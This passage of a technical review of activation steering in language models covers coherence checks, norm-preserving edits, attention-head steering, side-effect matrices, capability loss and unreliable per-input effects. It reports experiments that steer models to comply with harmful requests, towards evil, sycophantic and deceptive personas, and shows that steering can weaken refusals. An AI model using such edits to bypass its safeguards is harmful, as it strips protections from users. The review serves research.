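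Taimeskhanov and colleagues, by contrast, found that MMLU scores fell as they steered further towards evil. The difference may come from which tokens each group edited. Taimeskhanov and colleagues edited every token of the question, while Izawa and colleagues edited only the answer's tokens, and a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. An edit that ruins a long answer has little opportunity to affect one that short.

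Researchers need both perplexity and simple repetition rules to detect incoherent text, because each catches failures that the other misses. Perplexity can miss loops that the rules catch. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the model wrote placeholder text after a strong edit that suppressed several features jointly. None of the detector's three rules flagged this text, but its average negative log-probability per token was 1.41, compared with 0.32 without steering.

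Judge models can also count degenerate text as successful steering, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* reports for automated safety classifiers. A judge that looks only for the concept would give a top score to text that just repeats "ecstatic". The most direct safeguard is a separate coherence score. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), for example, reports that the strongest edits to Llama 3.2 3B lowered judged coherence, and accepts only settings with an average coherence score above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

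### Choosing the strength under a quality budget

The easiest remedy is to choose the strength more carefully. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step search. The first step finds the largest strength that doesn't cause clear collapse, in which most of the probability falls on a few tokens or the output no longer depends on the prompt. The second step searches below that limit for the strength at which the output expresses the concept most while the loss of quality stays within a set maximum, such as a fixed rise in cross-entropy.

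In the three-word example, a budget of 0.2 allows a strength of about 1.08. The probability of a joyful word is then 0.64, up from 0.33 without steering. At a strength of 2, this probability would be 0.84, but the cross-entropy would rise by about 0.7.

This method adds no computation while the model is running, but the search has to be repeated for each vector, layer and model. It is also only as reliable as its measure of quality. If the search had used MMLU scores to limit the loss of quality, it could have accepted settings at which the text in the persona experiments was already incoherent.

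### Rotating the state instead of lengthening it

Addition changes both the direction and the length of a state. Norm-preserving edits change only the direction. The simplest of them, spherical interpolation or Slerp, rotates the state towards the steering direction until the two have a chosen cosine similarity $\beta$. If the state $h$ and the direction $\hat v$ both have length 1, the result is

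$$x=\beta\,\hat v+\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;u$$

where $u$ is the part of $h$ perpendicular to $\hat v$, scaled to length 1. For a real state, the program then restores the original length.

If $h$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $\hat v$, rotating it with $\beta = 0.6$ gives $0.6\,\hat v+0.8\,h$. Adding $0.75\,\hat v$ to $h$ gives a vector in the same direction but with a length of 1.25. The next block normalises its input, so it computes the same update in both cases. However, what later layers add changes the direction of the longer state less. Rotation also brings every state to the same angle from $\hat v$, whatever its starting angle, while a fixed addition moves some states too far and others not far enough.

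Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, extend Slerp with a method called COAST. Many different states have the same cosine similarity to $\hat v$, and COAST searches among them for the one that minimises

$$(x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E\big[h_{\text{ref}}\,h_{\text{ref}}^{\top}\big]$$

where $h_{\text{ref}}$ is a state from ordinary text. Changes along directions in which ordinary states are large cost the most, because the model probably uses those directions for many other features. If all directions cost the same, the solution is Slerp.

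Nguyen and colleagues steered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests, where success is easy to score. They measured lost ability on six benchmarks with 100 questions each. On Gemma 2 9B, plain addition reached a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent but reduced performance by 10 to 20 per cent. At equal success rates, COAST's accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher than plain addition's. COAST slowed generation by 0.9 to 4.0 per cent.

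Most of this benefit seems to come from the rotation, because Slerp did almost as well. The table gives averages over all steering intensities.

| Model | Success, Slerp (%) | Success, COAST (%) | Accuracy, Slerp (%) | Accuracy, COAST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

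Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between the quantity that COAST minimises and accuracy on each benchmark. But they obtained the data points by varying the steering strength, so any measure that grows with strength would correlate similarly with accuracy.

The comparison is also relevant to the off-distribution explanation. A method designed to keep states within their usual range would penalise movement along directions that ordinary states rarely use, but COAST penalises those directions least. This did no clear harm, which suggests that leaving the usual range is not the only danger, though the edits may have been too similar to show a difference.

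### Editing selected attention heads

Izawa and colleagues tried to avoid side effects by editing only the parts of the model that produce the persona. They found that the persona direction changed sharply at one attention block, in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, and then stayed nearly constant in later layers. Within that block, they scored each head by the dot product between its contribution to the persona vector and the whole block's contribution. In each model, the same three heads, which they call Style Modulation Heads, stood out for all six personas.

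One experiment tested whether the high-scoring heads matter by setting their outputs to zero while Qwen had system prompts that asked for a persona. Removing such heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 sharply reduced the persona, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads did not reduce the persona.

They then compared edits at five places in the model by the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Editing only the three heads was best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For inducing humour in Qwen, editing the heads scored 60.7, and the usual edit to the residual stream after the feed-forward block scored 17.8. The three exceptions on Llama were the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, which an edit to the residual stream just after attention induced better. For hallucination, that edit scored 56.3, compared with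 38.5 for the heads.

Izawa and colleagues argue that editing the residual stream amplifies unrelated information that has accumulated there. But adding fixed vectors to attention heads, as both they and Li, Patel and colleagues did, also adds a fixed vector to the stream. The vector from the three heads differs because it leaves out everything that other components contributed to the difference of means. The improvement may therefore come from a cleaner vector rather than from where the edit is made.

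The method requires searching each model for the right heads, which may be harder in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers instead of one in Gemma 3 12B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

### Adapting the strength to the context

A fixed strength can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another. In the three-word example, "happy" is most probable at a strength of about 1.8. If the prompt raised the logit of "fine" from 2 to 4, the probability of "happy" would peak at about 3.1 instead. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the position of the peak generally depends on the context, which is a reason to adjust the strength for each prompt or token. They cite several methods that do this, including one that treats steering as a control problem and guarantees that states end up in a chosen region.

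The results described earlier suggest that varying the strength of an edit could help more than current rules do. When Finlayson and colleagues steered a model into Chinese, using the best possible strength for each token worked far better than using a single tuned strength, but their practical rule gained little. The varying strengths that Zhu and Zhu tested did not consistently improve on a short edit either. An adaptive rule also has to estimate the right strength from the state, which adds computation and another possible source of error.

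### Generating a new state with a flow model

A program can replace a hidden state with one that a separate network generates, instead of moving the state along a line. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network for each of three small models, using hidden states paired with short descriptions such as "Be helpful". Each network is a flow model, which gradually turns random noise into a realistic state that matches a description.

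To edit a state, the program runs the flow partly backwards under a description of the current behaviour, which removes some of the state's detail. It then runs the flow forwards under a description of the desired behaviour. The strength of the edit depends on how far back the program runs the flow. Because the network was trained on real states, its output should stay closer to them than adding a large vector would.

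The table compares UniSteer with contrastive activation addition and with LoReFT, the trained low-rank edit described earlier. Trait scores run from 0 to 100 and AxBench scores from 0 to 2.

| Test and method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona trait, addition | 67.3 | 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Persona trait, LoReFT | 20.8 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| Persona trait, UniSteer | 72.0 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
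| AxBench, addition | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| AxBench, LoReFT | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| AxBench, UniSteer | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On specific concepts, UniSteer clearly beat addition and beat LoReFT on two of the three models. On personas, its advantage over addition was large for one model and small for the other two. When each answer had to meet ten constraints at once, UniSteer raised the share that Qwen2.5 7B satisfied from 10.4 to 13.1 per cent, but it made no difference with five constraints.

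The persona scores are limited evidence about coherence, because Shi and colleagues averaged them only over answers with a coherence score above 40 out of 100. A method that often produced nonsense could still score well on the remaining answers. The AxBench score is better evidence because it includes fluency. Shi and colleagues did not test long texts, longer conversations or complex reasoning, where errors have more time to build up. The method also takes much more data and computation than addition, since it needs a corpus of about 270,000 examples, a separate flow model for each language model, and repeated runs of that flow model for every edit.

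## Unintended changes when the text stays fluent

An edit can leave the text fluent and still change behaviour unrelated to its target. For example, some edits pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards answering "yes" whatever the question. Researchers can miss such a change more easily than a loop of repeated words, because they find it only if they test for it.

### Overlapping directions

The simplest cause is geometric. Suppose $f$ is the direction for some other trait. Adding $\alpha v$ to a state changes its component along $f$ by

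$$f^{\top}(h+\alpha v)-f^{\top}h=\alpha\,f^{\top}v$$

If $f$ and $v$ both have length 1, $f^{\top}v$ is their cosine similarity. At a cosine of 0.5, moving a state two units along $v$ also moves it one unit along $f$. Nguyen and colleagues call this a collateral change, and they designed their method, COAST, to keep its average square small.

Directions for related traits often overlap, while random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions hardly do. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between a model's vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for power. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the vectors for extraversion and openness had a cosine similarity of 0.68, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism −0.55. For styles, *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity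 of 0.46 between casual and empathetic, and −0.45 between concise and expert, so steering towards concise answers also steers partly away from expert ones.

Ogasawara and colleagues also measured how such an overlap can affect behaviour. To make a model warm towards users without flattering them, they steered it with one vector for sycophancy and one for warmth.

| Edit | Sycophancy (%) | Warmth (%) |
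|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with their method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth. Adding warmth did not change sycophancy, but sycophancy was already close to its maximum, so this is weak evidence that the warmth vector has no effect on it.

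One remedy is to make the vectors orthogonal before using them. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* tried this for all its traits at once and found that steering became much weaker, which suggests that the shared part of the vectors does some of the useful work. Ogasawara and colleagues keep the original vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ and describe each state by how much of each it contains:

$$h = z_1u_1+z_2u_2+r$$

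where $r$ is the part of the state orthogonal to both. The program can then set $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately. This recovered some of the warmth, though not all of it. But by the formula, adding an amount to $z_1$ is the same as adding that amount of $u_1$, which is ordinary steering. The improvement therefore probably comes from how far the method moves a state along each vector, and not from the new coordinates themselves.

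The side effects of an overlap can be small. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for "nervous" also made a model more careless, because the two traits correlate, but the effect on carelessness was only 18 per cent as large as the effect on nervousness.

### Examples that differ in more than one trait

A vector can also contain a second trait because of the examples behind it, since averaging doesn't remove what correlates with the target. Suppose a trait has the direction $a$ and length has the direction $b$. If 90 per cent of the examples with the trait are long, compared with 40 per cent of those without it, the result is

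$$v = a + (0.9-0.4)\,b = a + 0.5\,b$$

Collecting more examples of the same kind only makes the estimate of 0.5 more precise. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as typical hidden differences, and warns that some imbalance can remain even in sets that researchers deliberately balanced.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, developed a way to split such a vector into components. They pair each state from the positive texts with the most similar state from the negative ones, so that the difference reflects the context more than the particular word. They then train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. To identify what each learned direction does, they steer a model with it and have a judge describe how the answers changed. A vector for unsafe answers, made by subtracting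 safe answers from unsafe ones, contained components related to refusing. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

Better example texts won't remove every side effect. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a study by Durmus and colleagues (2024) in which strengthening a feature for gender bias awareness made age bias worse. That feature's direction came from a sparse autoencoder, not from two contrasting sets of texts.

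### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Most studies check a few side effects that their authors thought of in advance. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects all the others. The behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include asking clarifying questions, making only the smallest necessary change to a program, and refusing borderline requests.

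They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, took the difference of means at the last prompt token, and scaled it to length 1. They then added the vector $v_i$ for behaviour $i$ at one layer near the middle of the model, at every prompt token and every generated token:

$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\,\bar n\,v_i$$

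Here $\bar n$ is the average length of a last-token state at that layer, so a strength of 0.02 adds a vector 2 per cent as long as a typical state. The analysis included only vectors that changed their target behaviour in the intended direction. Behaviours whose vectors failed this test still counted as possible side effects of other vectors.

To keep incoherent text out of the results, Ong and colleagues calibrated the range of steering strengths separately for each vector. They looked for the widest range in which every sampled text passed two checks: its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by no more than 20 per cent, and its ratio of unique content was at least 0.3. The upper ends of these ranges lay between 0.008 and 0.06 for Gemma 3 4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. Three vectors for the smaller Gemma model exceeded their limits because the calibration came after the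 experiment, but they account for 3.1 per cent of that model's total side effects.

Within each range, the researchers tried five evenly spaced strengths from negative to positive. They used 96 prompts from six kinds of situation, such as vague requests, programming tasks and angry customers, because a behaviour like empathy can appear only in conversations that call for it. They generated four answers to each prompt at each strength. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

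For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour $j$ as the strength of vector $i$ increased. Five strengths with four answers each give 20 answers per prompt. If answer $n$ has strength $a_n$ and score $y_n$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over the 20 answers, the slope of that line is

$$b_p=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{20}(a_n-\bar a)(y_n-\bar y)}{\sum_{n=1}^{20}(a_n-\bar a)^2}$$

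The average slope over all prompts is $M_{ij}$, an entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix. Steering towards $i$ also increases $j$ if the entry is positive and reduces it if the entry is negative. Since the range of steering strengths differs between vectors, they multiply each slope by the width of its range. For example, if the average score rises steadily from 2.0 at a strength of −0.02 to 2.4 at a strength of 0.02, the slope is 10 and the effect is $10\times0.04=0.4$ points. This effect is the difference between steering most strongly towards the behaviour and most strongly away from it, so the change relative to unsteered text is about half as large.

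They then tested whether each average slope differed from zero. Thousands of such tests per model would produce many apparent effects by chance alone, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5 per cent.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect (%) | 33 | 49 | 50 |
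| Average side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects above half a point (%) | 7 | 23 | 22 |

Some vectors had far more side effects than others. On Gemma 3 4B, the vector for initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions and next steps, changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed 9. The largest side effect on that model was a 1.09-point increase in initiative, caused by the vector for explaining policies clearly.

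Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This control covered only six combinations and one random seed, but an independent result supports it. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, adding a random unit vector orthogonal to the steering vector hardly changed how well two models could be steered towards formality, politeness or positive sentiment. The size of the side effects that Ong and colleagues found must therefore depend on the direction of the edit, not just on the hidden state being disturbed.

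The scores are less certain. The researchers built the matrix twice from separate halves of the prompts, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge from another model family also largely agreed with the first. But agreement with a human rater, one of the researchers, met their preset target on only 4 of 15 behaviours. The matrix is therefore a reliable record of how one judge model's scores change, but less reliable as a guide to what a person would notice.

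### One pattern behind many side effects

In all three models, a single pattern explains about 64 per cent of the variance across the thousands of entries in the matrix. It runs from punchy wording and minimal answers to behaviours that make an answer more elaborate, such as initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation. Many vectors move a model along this line, whatever behaviour they are named after. On Gemma 3 4B, for instance, the vector for minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points.

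A judge that gave longer answers higher scores would produce a similar pattern, but Ong and colleagues found that length accounts for at most 19 per cent of the measured effects. The choice of behaviours doesn't explain the pattern either. The behaviours vary fairly independently in unsteered text, where the most important pattern explains only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance in the scores, and steering makes them change together.

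Checking how elaborate the answers have become will therefore catch a good deal of what steering changed, but it will also miss a good deal. In 43 to 50 per cent of the significant effects, most of the change remained after the researchers subtracted the main pattern. On the two Gemma models, this remainder also included more than half of the effects on the core safety behaviours.

### When an effect and its reverse have opposite signs

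On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Researchers often check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, and here that check has to fail. Cosine similarity is symmetric:

$$\cos(v_A,v_B)=\cos(v_B,v_A)$$

The cosine gives one number for the pair, but the two effects have opposite signs. If a positive cosine predicts an increase and a negative cosine predicts a decrease, either sign gives the wrong prediction for one of the effects.

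The later layers can produce such a pair because they combine what they read from the stream. Suppose two numbers in a state stand for thoroughness and disclosed uncertainty, and the layers after the edit add half of the first number to the second while subtracting half of the second from the first. In matrix form,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

An edit of $(1,0)$, towards thoroughness, becomes $(1,0.5)$ downstream, so the model also discloses more uncertainty. An edit of $(0,1)$, towards disclosing uncertainty, becomes $(-0.5,1)$, so the model is also less thorough. The two edits have a cosine similarity of 0, and from that alone we would expect neither to change the behaviour the other targets.

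Opposite signs occurred in 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs in which both effects were significant (39 pairs on Gemma 3 4B, 95 on Gemma 3 12B and 53 on Qwen2.5 7B). When Ong and colleagues retested these pairs with a stricter criterion, they confirmed all 39 on Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 they could test on Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of the 53 on Qwen2.5 7B.

Even over all pairs, plain cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23 per cent, but the best version differed between models, and the researchers could identify it only from the measured effects.

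Steering towards harmless goals can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. A safety check based on the steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction could miss this, because Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models they tested.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Measuring a full matrix takes about 128,000 steered answers per model, so Ong and colleagues looked for a way to predict side effects from unsteered text. Their method uses 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model, the judge's scores, and the hidden states at both the layer that would be edited and one four or five layers later.

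They first fit a propagation map, a matrix $W$ that predicts the later state from the earlier one. They use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The product $Wv_i$ estimates what the steering vector $v_i$ will have become by the later layer.

They then train a behaviour probe for each of the 67 behaviours. This is a vector $r_j$ that predicts the judge's score for behaviour $j$ from the later state. The forecast combines the two:

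$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)^{\top}r_j$$

The forecast's sign predicts whether behaviour $j$ will increase or decrease, and its size is used for ranking. With the matrix $W$ from the example above and probes that each read off one number, the forecast is $+0.5$ for the effect of thoroughness on uncertainty and $-0.5$ for the reverse. The two forecasts can differ because the method represents the steered behaviour by a steering vector and the affected behaviour by a probe. A probe needs only examples of a behaviour in ordinary text, so the method can forecast changes in behaviours that no one has managed to steer.

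Ong and colleagues tested this by leaving out one behaviour at a time and predicting its side effects from the rest. They restricted the main test to the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Measurement noise limits the achievable correlation to about 0.8 to 0.9, so most of the structure remains unpredicted.

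The method was better at predicting the direction of an effect. Ong and colleagues selected the 10% of effects with the largest predicted size and checked whether the predicted signs were correct.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct signs among flagged effects, forecast (%) | 68 | 78 | 71 |
| Correct signs among flagged effects, cosine similarity (%) | 66 | 75 | 67 |
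| Largest measured effects that the forecast flagged (%) | 19 | 23 | 18 |
| Correct signs among those (%) | 90 | 97 | 91 |

Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time, so the forecast is clearly informative. However, it is only slightly more accurate than cosine similarity, and in a matched comparison the difference was not statistically significant on any of the models. Cosine similarity fails on pairs with opposite signs, but it does nearly as well overall because such pairs are a minority. The stronger arguments for the forecast are that it ranks a vector's side effects better and also works for behaviours without a steering vector.

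The third row of the table shows the more serious limit in practice. The forecast misses about four-fifths of the largest effects, although when it flags an effect that turns out to be large, it nearly always predicts the sign correctly. How much a behaviour changes depends mainly on the behaviour itself, since some respond to almost any vector. A list of the behaviours that had changed most in response to other vectors identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but making the list requires steering experiments.

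Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers ran the edit and gave the probes the actual change in the later state instead of the estimate $Wv_i$, the correlations hardly improved, except on Gemma 3 12B. When they refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlation on Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.33 to 0.65. The later state therefore contains much more information about side effects than probes can extract when they are trained on ordinary text, which fits them to features that accompany a behaviour but may not cause it.

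The study edited every token, so its matrices don't show whether a brief edit has the same side effects. One could test this by repeating part of the experiment with the edit on the last prompt token only, at strengths that change the target behaviour by the same amount.

### The cost in ability

A model can also lose abilities while its text stays fluent, as the arithmetic losses under full-sequence steering showed. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) made one of the first attempts to measure this loss in open-ended conversation. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from harmful answers by adding unnormalised differences of means at every token in layers 2 to 22. They measured ability with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades, and safety with an attack that supplies the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

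They also trained a version of the model to tolerate steering. If $p_v$ is the steered model's next-token distribution and $p$ the original model's, the training minimises

$$\mathbb E_{v}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_v(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

on ordinary prompts $x$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The model learns to answer ordinary questions as if the vector weren't there. Attack prompts are unlike the training data, so the vector should still work on them.

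| Size of the strength | MT-Bench, original | Attacks that succeed, original (%) | MT-Bench, trained | Attacks that succeed, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 92 | 6.63 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 86 | 6.43 | 88 |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 74 | 5.17 | 74 |

At the highest strength, the training recovered 0.5 of the 1.86 points lost to steering, with no loss of protection. At a strength of 0.5, it recovered most of the loss, but slightly more attacks succeeded, so part of that gain may come from weakening the vector's effect. Stickland and colleagues also tried steering only the prompts that a classifier had marked as unsafe. This preserved far more ability, because most ordinary requests were no longer steered, but it gave slightly less protection.

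Later studies more often report MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and their results vary widely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering by Rimsky and colleagues lowered scores by only a couple of points at strengths of 1 and −1. Chen and colleagues (2025) also used MMLU in *Persona Vectors*, which introduced steering vectors for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. Following them, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,000 MMLU questions and found that 11 models steered towards moral concepts largely kept their accuracy. But a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a model still writes well, because in the persona experiments of Izawa and colleagues the score hardly changed even when the text had become incoherent.

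Steering can also cause unintended changes in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.3 70B. With one method, the model's MMLU score stayed within about 3 points of its unsteered score. With another, which edits only tokens whose states fall on the wrong side of a boundary, the score dropped 16 points when steering for honesty. Neutral text fell on the dishonest side of that boundary in this model, so the method kept editing answers that needed no correction.

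In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found large performance losses with Auto Steer. This Goodfire tool takes a request such as "be funny" and selects sparse-autoencoder features and their values. They asked two Llama models 171 MMLU questions in each of 14 styles and had them reason before answering.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no request for a style (%) | 64.1 | 85.5 |
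| Accuracy, style requested in the prompt (%) | 66.2 | 86.9 |
| Accuracy, Auto Steer (%) | 46.3 | 73.4 |
| Coherence (1 to 5), no request for a style | 4.57 | 4.95 |
| Coherence (1 to 5), Auto Steer | 2.24 | 3.89 |

The larger model lost less, but its score still fell by 12 points. Many of these answers weren't fluent, and Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, which often happened in incoherent text. The study therefore measures how much scores fall at this tool's automatic settings, but we can't tell from it how much of the drop comes from lost knowledge and how much from incoherent text.

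The broadest comparison so far is SteerScope, a benchmark that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with up to 500 concepts. They measured how well each method's answers expressed the concept and checked for eleven possible side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The composite score is the average loss, with each loss divided by the range of its scale, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of 10 per cent of the range.

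With most methods, side effects grew as the concept became more prominent. A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token, raised the 9B model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side-effect score of 0.12. No steering method expressed the concept better than a well-written prompt without also having larger side effects. Methods trained on examples usually balanced concept expression against side effects better than methods that only compute a direction, such as the difference of means.

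The composite score probably understates how much steering changes, because it counts improvements as negative losses, so an unintended gain on one test can cancel an unintended loss on another. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A general disturbance would not depend on the vector's sign in this way, so these changes fit the explanation that directions overlap.

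Testing only in English can also hide side effects. On Gemma 2 2B, steering with the difference of means raised concept expression by 0.31 points both in English and in four other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

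## Why the same edit succeeds on one input and fails on another

Early steering papers mostly reported average effects, which can hide opposite effects on different prompts. If an edit moves half of the prompts 3 points towards a behaviour and the other half 1 point away, the average gain of 1 point makes the edit look mildly effective on all of them.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at single inputs instead. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitudes, such as a desire to avoid being shut down. Each question had two options labelled A and B, one that showed the behaviour ($y^+$) and one that didn't ($y^-$). They measured which way the model leaned by the difference between the two logits:

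$$m(x)=\mathrm{logit}(y^{+}\mid x)-\mathrm{logit}(y^{-}\mid x)$$

Tan and colleagues added an unnormalised difference-of-means vector at the last prompt token of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they fitted a line to the resulting values of $m$ and called its slope the input's steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour, and they call such inputs anti-steerable.

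In several of the sets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning the edit pushed the model's output away from the intended behavior. Sets with a low median often split into two groups of inputs, and in some cases the edit had the intended effect on one group and the opposite effect on the other.

The answer format explained part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the target answer, so the vector couldn't just encode "A". Yet in some sets the vector worked better when the target answer was A, and in others when it was B. The usual corrections for letter preference don't help here, because a plain preference for one letter would raise $m$ by the same amount at every strength without changing the slope. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variance in steerability in some sets, but most of it remained unexplained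 in others.

A new search on the worst sets found the same best layer for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer wasn't the cause. Steering also worked poorly on much the same sets in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between their steerabilities. The difficulty therefore seems to come mostly from the behaviour or the examples used to define it.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. At a strength of 1, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

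Raising the strength is a poor remedy. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the logits for nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. An edit that strong succeeds partly by weakening the prompt's influence on the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output stops depending on the prompt at very large strengths.

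### Which behaviours respond

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in five categories. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with a difference-of-means vector computed from 200 examples per behaviour. They tried strengths from 1 to 20 and did not mention normalisation. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The baseline in the table is the same model with a prompt telling it whom to play.

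| Category | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In the fifth category, style and format, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than the prompt on capital letters.

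Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. Jumle's failure to store facts in a vector fits this. The ranking of categories in the table was nearly reversed, though, in Bas and Novak's separate search over strengths, where archetypes and formats peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower. Only public figures did badly in both analyses.

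Steered outputs were also less coherent and less relevant than prompted ones. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, the second of which was a GPT-4 model. These are averages over all trials. If they include the strongest settings, where coherence came close to zero, a well-tuned edit would lose less.

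In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how narrow the useful range can be. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at many strengths, and had a judge label each of 1.4 million answers as under-steered, successful or over-steered. They excluded every concept-prompt pair in which the unsteered answer already showed the concept. Between 11 and 23 per cent of answers were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates are low partly because they include strengths that were far too small or too large. Surface features such as emojis or upper case had the lowest success rates, at 7 to 15 per cent.

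Some concepts could be steered well over a wide range of strengths, while for others a small increase in strength took the answers from under-steered to over-steered. The prompt also mattered, but less than the concept.

### The linear representation hypothesis

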